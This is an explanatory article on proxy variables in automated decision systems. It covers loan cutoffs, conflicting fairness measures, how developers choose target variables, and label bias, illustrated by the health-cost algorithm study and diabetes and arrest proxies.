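# Proxy variables in automated decisions and their conflicts with other goals

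## What a proxy is in an automated decision

A proxy variable is a measured quantity that people use in place of one they cannot measure or are not allowed to use. Police forces count arrests to estimate crime, and colleges use grades to judge learning. An automated decision system is software that uses information about a person to make or recommend a decision about them, such as whether to grant them a loan, what to charge them for car insurance, or whether to give them extra medical care. Most of these systems contain a statistical model fitted to records of past cases. The model predicts one recorded quantity from a fixed list of recorded facts, and often neither is quite what the people who ordered the system had in mind.

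### One loan from start to finish

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) catalogues the choices behind automated decision systems, using lending as a running example. A loan decision illustrates all the parts of such a system.

The lender's *goal* is to lend to people who will repay. This goal refers to the applicant's creditworthiness, which is a *construct*, a quality that nobody can observe directly. A model cannot learn from something nobody has recorded, so the developers pick a *target variable*, an outcome that appears in the lender's files. Here it might be whether a past borrower fell 90 days behind within two years, which the lender counts as a default. Next they choose the *inputs*, facts known on the day of the application, such as income, repayment history and perhaps zip code (the US postal code). Fitting the model means finding the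 pattern in past loans that links the inputs to the target.

For a new applicant, the model produces a *score*, in this case an estimated probability of default. A *decision rule* then turns the score into a yes or a no. The lender designs that rule to serve an *objective*, the quantity the whole system is set to maximise, which for this lender is expected profit. If the lender says yes, the borrower later repays or defaults, and that outcome is added to the data used to train the next model. A refused applicant leaves no repayment record, a gap that researchers call selective labels.

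The decision rule takes a little arithmetic. Suppose the lender gains 100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 600 on a default. If the probability of default is p, the expected gain from approving is

100 × (1 − p) − 600 × p = 100 − 700p

Refusing a loan leaves the lender with no gain or loss, so approving is at least as good when the expected profit, 100 − 700p, is zero or more. This means p is at most 1/7, or about 14%. An applicant with a 10% risk earns the lender 30 on average, while one with a 20% risk loses it 40. For any other loan, the cutoff is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

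The lender rejects all applicants at 20% risk, even though four out of five of them would repay. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version of this calculation and points out that when one mistake is much worse than the other, it can be right to act as if the less likely outcome were true. Software does not do this by default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide for users of the popular programming library scikit-learn, warns that the library's standard cutoff of 50% is probably wrong for the task at hand. With that cutoff, the lender would approve someone with a 40% risk, at an expected loss of 180.

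It is easy to miscount the costs of a decision. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants comes with a cost table that assigns 5 to the loss on a bad loan, 1 to the profit forgone by refusing a good customer, and 0 to refusing a bad customer. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the customer was. The cutoff is a 1/6 chance of default either way, but the totals are wrong. If the bank lends to one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each, it loses 4. If it lends to four good customers, it gains 4. The difference is 8, but the table gives 6. Elkan recommends measuring every gain and loss against the bank's position before the decision.

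The cutoff also depends on the score being accurate. If applicants scored at a 10% risk of default actually default 20% of the time, the lender loses an average of 40 on each of them while expecting to earn 30. The calculation also counts only the lender's money and leaves out how the loan or the refusal affects the applicant.

### Where the proxies enter

The target variable is usually itself a proxy. Falling 90 days behind is an imperfect measure of being a bad risk, since one borrower may miss payments because the local factory closed, while another keeps up by borrowing elsewhere. A target variable that stands in for a construct is a *target proxy*, and *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) calls the mismatch between them the "construct gap". Courts that use software to help decide whom to release before trial have the same problem. They may want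 to predict criminal activity, but nobody can observe all of it (*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, 2022). When the gap is wider for some groups than for others, the result is label bias.

An *input proxy* is an input that carries information about something else, often something that simply hasn't been measured. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of an insurer that charges more for a bright red sports car, using the car as a sign of how its owner drives. A careful owner may well resent this. Repayment history is also an input proxy, and it can mislead. Mitchell and colleagues note that it may count only loans from formal banks, and so understate the record of immigrants who borrowed and repaid informally.

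The more contentious input proxies carry information about a *protected trait*, a characteristic such as race or sex that the law forbids lenders and others to base certain decisions on. Zip code is the standard example in the United States, because many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares the sentences "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" and "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first is about association, or how well one could guess an applicant's race from the zip code. The second is about the model, and is true only if zip code affects the score. Both the association and the effect come in degrees. Several inputs that seem innocent individually can also form a proxy together. Whether something is a proxy depends on facts about the population. In a town with no segregation, for example,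 a zip code would reveal nothing about race. This is why *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines the term relative to background knowledge.

A *group proxy* is used later, to check the decisions. Lenders often have no record of an applicant's race, so an auditor comparing approval rates has to estimate it, for instance from surname and address. The same address can therefore be an input proxy in the model and part of a group proxy in the audit of that model. Lenders asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency responsible for the main federal rules on credit discrimination, for an assurance that they could keep using such estimates of race. The CFPB declined to include one in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

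Researchers use "proxy" both for a variable that stands in for a forbidden trait and for a recorded outcome that stands in for the real one, which causes some confusion. Tschantz calls the forbidden trait the "target" and explicitly sets aside the second kind of proxy.

Lenders cannot avoid proxies, because they have to predict the future from what they know today. Waiting does not help much, because lenders later see payments, not creditworthiness itself, and only for people who got loans. Tschantz reports that few researchers favour deleting the protected trait from the inputs, because a learning algorithm can effectively recreate it from the rest. Deleting every input linked to the trait would leave very little to predict with. When race is missing from the files, auditors can compare racial groups only by estimating it. Developers and auditors can choose only which proxies to use and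 how much error to accept.

### Four ways to measure the decisions

An invented example can define the measures. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each, and the model gives only two scores, 10% and 40%. In group A, 70 people score 10% and 30 score 40%. In group B, 50 score 10% and 50 score 40%. The lender applies its 14% cutoff to everyone, so it approves those who score 10% and refuses those who score 40%. Suppose also that someone knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid, although no one knows this in practice.

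| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of decisions that match the outcome | (63 + 12) / 100 = 75% | (45 + 20) / 100 = 65% |
| Calibration: share of people scored 10% who default | 7 / 70 = 10% | 5 / 50 = 10% |
| Calibration: share of people scored 40% who default | 12 / 30 = 40% | 20 / 50 = 40% |
| Error rate: share of would-be repayers refused | 18 / 81 = 22% | 30 / 75 = 40% |
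| Error rate: share of would-be defaulters approved | 7 / 19 = 37% | 5 / 25 = 20% |
| Approval rate | 70 / 100 = 70% | 50 / 100 = 50% |

Accuracy is the most familiar of these measures and the least useful for this lender. If the lender approved all 200 people, its accuracy would rise to 81% in group A and 75% in group B, but it would lose 10,800 instead of earning the 3,600 it makes with the cutoff. This is because accuracy counts rejecting a good customer and approving someone who defaults as equal mistakes, though a default costs the lender six times as much.

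The cutoff depends on calibration, which is perfect in both groups here. Yet applicants in group B who would have repaid are nearly twice as likely to be refused as those in group A who would have repaid. Mitchell and colleagues review several proofs that these measures conflict in general, including one by Kleinberg and coauthors. A score that is calibrated within each group cannot also give people with the same outcome the same average score in both groups, unless the groups have equal default rates or the model predicts perfectly. In this invented example, the default rates are 19% and 25%.

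COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, became the subject of a public dispute in 2016. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that among defendants labelled high-risk, about the same proportion of each race was rearrested. Both statements were correct. The tool could not have satisfied both standards, because the two groups had different rearrest rates and its predictions were imperfect.

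All the measures except the approval rate depend on the recorded outcome. If the target proxy is inaccurate for one group, accuracy, calibration and error rates will be wrong for that group too, and none of them can be used to detect the error. The approval rate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether anyone repays.

### What proxies come into conflict with

The loan example shows how proxies can conflict with fairness, accuracy about the real goal, the welfare of the people the decision is about, and the law.

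If the lender wanted to approve 70% of group B as well, it would have to accept 20 people at 40% risk. Twelve would repay and eight would default, and the lender would lose 3,600, which is all it had earned from both groups together. A better model might reduce that loss, but whether approval rates should be equal is a question of fairness that more data will not settle.

Better prediction does not necessarily bring the lender closer to its goal, either. Even a model that forecast missed payments almost perfectly could misjudge creditworthiness, if missed payments are a poor measure of it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cautions that people sometimes blame the target when they really object to the goal. For example, a lender that earns most from late fees, and predicts them, has a target that fits its goal very well.

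The applicants' welfare becomes a separate consideration when their gains and losses differ from the lender's. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the usual evaluations treat every wrong refusal as equally harmful, although being refused a loan for education can change a person's life far more than being refused one for a holiday home. Approval can also do harm, since a borrower who cannot repay ends up with a worse credit record. A system that can only approve or refuse applications cannot offer a longer loan at lower interest, which might have suited both lender and applicant better.

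American law separates two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is treating people differently because of a protected trait, either openly or through a stand-in chosen for that purpose. *Disparate impact* is an unjustified difference in outcomes between groups under a rule that does not mention the trait. Under the older federal credit rules, a legitimate business need could justify a difference if the lender could not reasonably meet that need as well by less unequal means. In April 2026 the CFPB removed that test because it had concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, but it kept the ban on neutral-looking criteria that lenders design or apply as deliberate proxies. The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, has since sued over the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).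 Other federal and state laws still recognise disparate impact, so leaving zip code in the model may expose a lender to a claim under one of them, while setting a separate cutoff for each racial group to close the gap would be disparate treatment.

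## How developers turn a goal into a variable a model can predict

Unlike the lender in the loan example, real teams rarely settle on a target variable in one step. They start with a loosely worded goal and data collected for another purpose, and they adjust both until a model can connect them. This work is called *problem formulation*. CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted guide to data-mining projects, places it mainly in an opening phase, when managers explain what they want. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a team at work and found that the problem kept changing until the project ended.

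### From "good leads" to a credit score above 500

One of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, which they call DataVector. A subsidiary they call CarCorp sold leads to car dealers. A lead was the name, address, job and housing details of someone who wanted a car loan but had a poor credit score or little credit history.

CarCorp wanted to stop dealers from taking their business elsewhere, and its project manager believed that better leads would keep them. Some colleagues judged a lead by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all accepted that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the dealer could arrange financing for the person. Dealers had different approval rules, so the first target variable was each dealer's own approval decision.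 The model would send each person to the dealer most likely to approve them.

CarCorp lacked the data to predict that target. It handled nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, and dealers had little reason to do so. The data scientists advised the company to start collecting these decisions and looked for a substitute target in the meantime.

Credit scores looked promising because dealers relied on them. However, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law, barred CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent, and people had no reason to give that to a company that made no loans. CarCorp did have approximate ranges for about 100,000 people, roughly a tenth of its leads, and planned to learn from those to predict the range for everyone else. But the ranges overlapped. One supplier might use 476–525 where another used 451–500 and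 501–550. CarCorp got around this by making the target a yes-or-no question, whether the score was above 500. Business analysts had suggested this cutoff because, according to market research and industry wisdom, a score over 500 greatly improved a person's chances.

The team tried this target last and could not predict it well. Too many people fell in the 476–525 range, which straddles the cutoff. The best models did only slightly better than a coin flip in that range. Free tax statistics by zip code did not help. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but the data scientist could not tell whether it would help without buying it, and the company decided not to. The project stopped two months later.

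Passi and Barocas describe the result as a chain of proxies. A score above 500 stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for the ability to get financing, which stood in for quality. By the end, a business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling low scores apart, although nobody had set out to do that.

Each change of target also changed who would hear from a dealer. Matching people to dealers would have given almost everyone a chance with some dealer, but it would also have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past approvals. The 500 cutoff would have dropped everyone predicted to fall below it, including people some dealer might have financed, but it might also have introduced dealers to customers they had tended to overlook. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer.

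The team never openly debated fairness, though it could have done so when it defined quality entirely from the dealers' side, or when it gave up on dealer decisions. The 500 cutoff was the easiest chance to miss, because the team introduced it to fix overlapping ranges, even though it was also a rule about who was worth a dealer's time. The team could also have raised fairness when it tried zip code data, since zip code can closely track race, but Passi and Barocas report only that the data failed to improve the model.

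### Making do with the data at hand

Later interviews suggest that other data scientists work much as this team did. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care. "Bricolage" means making things from whatever is at hand, and the interviewees built target variables in a similar way. They were flexible about validity, meaning whether the target measured the right thing, and often strict about accuracy. One required a score of at least 0.7 on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that interviewees were stricter about accuracy because it comes as a single number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

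This can push a project towards whatever is easiest to predict. One interviewee set out to predict health complications from diabetes, starting with heart disease. When that proved hard, the interviewee switched to kidney function, which the available blood markers tracked so closely that they were nearly part of its definition. This made it unclear whether the model had learned anything. The interviewee accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter for a model meant for clinical use.

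Another interviewee improvised a useful measure of new college students' work ethic, which no database records. The interviewee predicted each student's grades from their test scores and treated grades well below the prediction as a sign of poor work ethic. The flagged students were more willing to copy homework, and the predictions correlated with who stayed and graduated. The fifteen interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks and none worked in lending, so the study is weak evidence of how common each habit is.

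### Why the choice is a value judgement

Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst made a related argument in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), which Passi and Barocas summarise. An employer who wants "good" employees has to define "good" before a model can identify them. If the employer picks sales figures because they are easy to count, the model will not account for whether someone helps colleagues. The employer has to judge whether that matters, because no dataset can settle the question.

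The choice of target can also determine whether a model has a disparate impact. The quality it measures may be more common in some groups than others, the records may be less accurate for one group, or the available inputs may predict the target less well for one group. An employer could even choose a target because it correlates with race, which would be disparate treatment but hard to prove.

In awarding college scholarships, the right variable to predict depends on the college's goal. Suppose full tuition is $20,000 a year. A college can give all of it to one student who could not otherwise attend, or offer $5,000 each to four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four would still pay $15,000 each per year, or $240,000 in total over four years. A model that predicts how applicants respond to discounts would lead the college to the second plan, which does raise more revenue.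 A college that wanted the most diverse class likely to graduate would need a model with a different target.

*FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) is a hiring simulator in which users define their own target variable for a good employee and see how the definition affects fairness.

### Three targets for the same loan

Missed payments are a familiar proxy for creditworthiness, and *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) uses them as its example, but a lender could choose another. The table compares three possible proxies for a five-year loan.

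| Target variable | Data the lender needs | How long it must wait | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default within two years | Its own payment records | Two years after making the loan | People who keep up early payments, whatever that costs them |
| Lifetime profit | All payments and fees, plus the costs of funding and collection | Up to five years, or longer if repeat business counts | The lender, and borrowers who pay a lot in interest and fees |
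| Borrower's financial health | Income, savings, other debts and unpaid bills, with and without the loan | Until the loan has had time to help or harm, with no obvious end date | People whose finances the loan improves most |

Four hypothetical borrowers show how much these can differ. Ana repays the loan in full after six months, earning the lender 20. Ben pays late every month, covers the fees by borrowing elsewhere, and earns the lender 180. Carla loses her job, falls 90 days behind in month 15, then catches up and finishes the loan, earning the lender 90. Dev pays on time for 30 months and then stops, and the lender loses 300.

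If the target is default within two years, Carla is the only bad customer. If it is lifetime profit, Ben ranks first and Dev last. If it is the borrower's financial health, the lender perhaps should have refused Ben, while Carla's loan may have bought the car that got her to her next job.

The two-year target is the easiest to use. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* calls this kind of target a "target of convenience". A shorter window gives the lender newer data but misses more late defaults. Lifetime profit avoids the arbitrary window, but a lender that waits five years to measure it will train its model on old loans, and the economy may have changed since they were made. The lender can instead estimate the final profit from the first year or two, but that estimate is another proxy.

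A more basic difficulty with financial health is that if the lender predicts only how well off borrowers will be, it will favour people who are already well off. To find the people a loan would help, it has to estimate how each would do with and without the loan, and it can never observe both outcomes for the same person. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug, who needs to know what difference the drug will make.

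An American programme scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 by how likely they were to use up their benefits, and required those with high scores to attend job services. An evaluation reviewed by Liu and colleagues found that people's predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them.

### The applicants nobody lent to

All three targets have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are missing for refused applicants. A survey could measure those applicants' finances, but it would show only how they managed without the loan.

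Suppose 100 past applicants had irregular incomes. Loan officers approved 20 of them for reasons that never reached the files, such as large savings, and refused the other 80. Two of the 20 defaulted, so a model trained on these loans estimates a 10% default risk for applicants with irregular incomes. If 24 of the 80 refused applicants would also have defaulted, the true rate is 26%. With its 14% cutoff, the lender will now approve all such applicants, expecting to earn an average of 30 on each but losing 82. Testing the model on past loans will not reveal the mistake, because officers approved those loans too. The model can also overestimate risk. If officers refused everyone of a certain kind, the lender has no records to show that many would have repaid.

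A lender can fill the gap by randomly approving a few applicants it would normally refuse. With the figures used so far, each applicant with a 40% risk of default costs the lender 180 on average, and some of these borrowers will have a default on their record.

The same gap appears outside lending. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had built an accurate model to flag clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease. The data scientist then realised that only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had test results, while the clinic would use the model on everyone. The team found no workaround and dropped the project.

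### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that problems like these undermine predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then basing a decision on the prediction. They collected 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail, listing the construct and the target variable for each.

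| System | Construct | Target variable |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care placement or repeated referrals within two years |
| HireVue | Job performance | Varies by job, such as sales or client ratings |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out of college | Varies by college, such as enrolment the next autumn |
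| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Apparently repayment or future salary |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone assessed the user as high-risk |
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health care costs |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or policy lapse |

Wang and colleagues argue that developers report accuracy in predicting the target but make promises about the construct. Navigate's records may count a student who takes a semester off for a family emergency as a dropout. A borrower with a high future salary may not spend it on repaying an Upstart loan. Allegheny County can record which children enter foster care, but it has no complete record of which ones suffer maltreatment. A high score also brings a family more scrutiny, which makes removal more likely, so the tool can help cause the outcome it predicts. Social scientists use imperfect proxies too, but they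 mostly study groups, Wang and colleagues point out, whereas these systems make decisions about individuals.

Wang and colleagues rate the evidence of a mismatch as concrete for COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and ImpactPro, and as partial for the other five, in some cases because the companies disclose so little. The mismatch is one of seven flaws they describe. In the 2023 draft, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate" and wanted developers to have to justify them. In the abstract of the published version, they argue instead that the approach fails "on its own terms".

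Defenders of prediction reply that some decisions need only a good forecast. Jon Kleinberg and coauthors made this case in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015) with the example of an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the weather, so to decide whether to take it, you only need to know whether it will rain. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) credits this idea with inspiring influential studies of health policy, courts and hiring.

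Kleinberg and coauthors' main example was hip and knee replacement. Some patients die within a year of surgery, too soon to benefit. They calculated that giving the riskiest 10% of operations to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues object that this is almost four people for every futile operation avoided, and that survival is a poor measure of how much a patient values a new knee. They concede that the objection is weaker if doctors reallocate only the riskiest 1%. Their ratio also leaves out the benefit to the lower-risk patients who would get the operations.

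Another defence is that the alternatives also have targets, but vaguer ones. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a study by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang of how American housing authorities set priorities by hand. The authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the purpose of the aid, and rarely explained why. A model would have forced officials to name their goal. Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test hand-written rules too, and that such rules can include values that a single target would miss. For example, American health workers got early COVID-19 vaccines partly to recognise the risks they had taken, and the public could understand and debate that rule.

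The mismatch argument is a good reason to demand evidence for each target but a weaker reason to give up prediction, because loan officers and judges also rely on imperfect signs of what they care about. More recently, researchers have begun to study what predictions change. Liu and colleagues, who include all four critics, report mixed results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the advice and the data together, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropout found weak effects or none.

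Sometimes it may be better not to predict anything about individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) reports a mathematical model in which aiding selected individuals works better than aiding whole units, such as schools or neighbourhoods, only when the units are fairly equal and the budget is large.

### Writing the choice down

Liu and colleagues advise teams to start formulating the problem before they look at any data, by discussing goals, success criteria and risks with the system's stakeholders. It makes sense to write down the result, so that a team that later changes its target can see what it is giving up. A short record for the lender might look like this.

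| Entry | What the lender writes |
|---|---|
| Goal | Lend to people who will repay |
| Construct | Creditworthiness: the ability to repay this loan on the agreed terms |
| Target variable | 90 days behind within two years |
| Targets rejected | Lifetime profit, because of the five-year wait and the reward for late fees; financial health, because the lender lacks the data |
| Known gaps | Misses defaults after month 24; counts people who fall behind and catch up; no outcomes for refused applicants |
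| Approved by | A named manager who answers for lending decisions, with the date and reasons |

The entry for known gaps starts as a list of gaps the lender suspects and can check with statistical tests. The approval entry matters most when the target changes partway through. At CarCorp, a manager would have had to approve the 500 cutoff as a decision about which people dealers would hear about.

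## When the predicted outcome misstates the goal for some groups

Every target proxy is inaccurate for some people. If it is off by the same amount for everyone, a hospital that picks the patients with the highest scores will still pick the right ones. The errors matter much more when they differ between groups, a problem called label bias ("label" is another word for the target variable).

To put it as a formula, take everyone in group g who has the same inputs x. The error in the proxy for these people is

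b(x, g) = E[proxy | x, g] − E[construct | x, g]

where E means the expected value, or average. There is label bias when b differs between two groups with the same inputs.

Suppose a hospital wants to give extra care to its sickest patients, and chooses them by predicting next year's medical costs. Patients in group A cost 1,000 a year for each chronic condition. Patients in group B find it harder to see a doctor, so they cost only 800. If each condition counts as 1,000 of need, to put need in the same units as cost, a patient with four conditions has a need of 4,000. The expected cost is 4,000 in group A, an error of zero, and 3,200 in group B, an error of −800. If the hospital admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least 4,000, patients in group A get in with four conditions, while those in group B must have five.

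The predictions in this example are perfect, so a more accurate model would not help. Because the two groups cost different amounts per condition, any single cost cutoff corresponds to a different number of conditions in each group. If both groups cost 800 per condition, the hospital could solve the problem by lowering its cutoff to 3,200.

### The health-cost study

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used. The algorithm selected patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

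The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Each score came from the previous year's insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who decided whether the programme would help them.

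Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At equal scores, black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier clinical research, the team estimated that these two gaps correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

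The algorithm predicted total medical spending, and black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the overall difference. The researchers suggest that poorer patients struggle with transport, work and childcare, and that black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. They cite a trial in which black patients randomly assigned to black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors.

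The team estimated how many black patients the algorithm had passed over by running a simulation that replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The black share of the automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital probably couldn't achieve that large an increase, because the simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which a model can only predict.

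The next experiment better shows what a hospital could do. The team trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the target variable, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients with the top 3% of scores under each model.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
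| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting health conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of selected people who were black. The group selected this way accounted for 4.4 percentage points less of the spending and 4.3 points more of the illness.

The manufacturer had reasons to choose costs. Insurance files record them well, and care management programmes are partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries had also judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted costs. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget might therefore do better to predict avoidable costs.

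Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had enrolled the same number of people, choosing those with the worst predicted health, the figure would have been 29.2%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training method but changed the target to an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

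The number of chronic conditions is itself a target proxy. It gives mild and severe illnesses the same weight and misses undiagnosed ones. If black patients see doctors less often, the count may understate how ill they are, and the real gap would then be wider than the one the team measured. The laboratory results are useful because they don't depend on a diagnosis, but they exist only for patients who had the tests.

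These results describe the algorithm as it was in the 2010s. When the study came out, the new target was still a prototype that the team hoped to include in a later version. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations published since then, advises those who document health data to point out labels at high risk of bias. It lists proxy variables among the risks and gives the use of cost to estimate need as an example. But a later review, *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, reports that researchers still often measure health by spending or by how often people use services.

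Another team reanalysed the study's data with AEquity, a measure based on how easily a model can learn from each group's records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that high-risk black and white patients differed significantly when selected by predicted costs, but not when selected by predicted chronic conditions. Significant racial differences remained among lower-risk patients. Because the reanalysis used the same patients, it does little to show whether other hospitals had the problem.

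### Why the usual checks missed it

The algorithm was meant to predict cost, and it did so well for both black and white patients. At the median score, black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore roughly calibrated for cost in both groups, and an auditor who compared predictions with recorded costs would have passed it.

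Comparing selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those whom the hospital identified automatically, so the algorithm seemed to favour them, but they were so much sicker on average that an accurate measure of need would have selected even more of them. Comparing average spending would also have been misleading. Black patients cost more overall, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they had more illnesses, even though they received less care for each illness.

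*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives a formal definition that explains why these checks fail. The definition uses the best possible model of the proxy, which takes each person's group as an input. The proxy is biased if people from different groups who get the same score from this model differ, on average, in the true outcome. Because the model already predicts the proxy as well as possible, no test against the proxy can reveal this bias.

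A developer can introduce this bias by trying to improve calibration. In the earlier hospital example, patients cost 1,000 per condition in group A and 800 in group B. If the groups are the same size and the model knows only how many conditions each patient has, it will predict the average, 900 per condition. With a cutoff of 4,000, patients in both groups need five conditions to qualify, which is fair. But an auditor checking costs will object that the model predicts 4,500 for every patient with five conditions, when those in group A cost 5,000 and those in group B cost 4,000. If the developer responds by adding group membership as an input, the predictions become exact, but group A patients now qualify with four conditions while group B patients still need five.

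The real algorithm was biased even though it did not use race. It used past costs, which can provide a model with much the same information, because a patient who has trouble getting care one year will probably have trouble the next.

In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that an algorithm that predicts a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it on a large scale. They consider this mechanism harder to detect than others that researchers have described. In their title, A is the outcome in the records and B is what the decision-maker wants. Their examples come from health care, but they expect the same problem in other important social sectors. Obermeyer and colleagues had already suggested hiring and credit as candidates. Hiring algorithms may predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect the supervisors' prejudices,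 and credit scores predict outcomes related to income, which carry over inequalities in jobs and pay.

### A diagnosis in place of a blood test

Label bias is easiest to study when a dataset contains both the proxy and a better measure for the same people. An American health survey did this for diabetes by giving participants a blood test and asking whether a doctor had ever told them they had the disease. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) compared the two measures using data from about 18,000 adults.

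The researchers first trained a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a person with diabetes, using the person's age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. They then compared its risk estimates with a fuller measure that counted people as diabetic if either a blood test or a doctor had found the disease. The model underestimated the risk for every group, but by more for black, Asian and Hispanic people than for white people. A likely reason is that people in these three groups see doctors less often, so more of their diabetes goes undiagnosed.

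The model made these errors even though race was one of its inputs. Using the same data, the researchers also predicted the fuller measure without race. Among people with an estimated risk of 1%, about 0.5% of white people and 1.6% of Asian people had diabetes. Adding race corrected this discrepancy, but it cannot correct label bias, because a model trained on diagnoses uses race to learn how often doctors diagnose each group.

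The error affects who gets tested. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use a risk cutoff of 1.5%, above which a typical patient benefits from screening. A clinic that applied this cutoff to the diagnosis model would leave out some patients whose real risk exceeds it, most often in the groups that doctors already underdiagnose. Without a test, those patients are less likely to get a diagnosis, so the next set of training data could record them as healthy. This is a demonstration with survey data, and they did not test a model that any clinic was using.

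### Arrest in place of offending

Courts cannot measure offending directly, so tools such as COMPAS rely on arrest records, even though many crimes never lead to an arrest. Some researchers therefore prefer to check these tools against arrests for violent crime. They argue that police have less discretion over violent offences, and that the racial mix of people arrested for them roughly matches victims' reports of who committed them.

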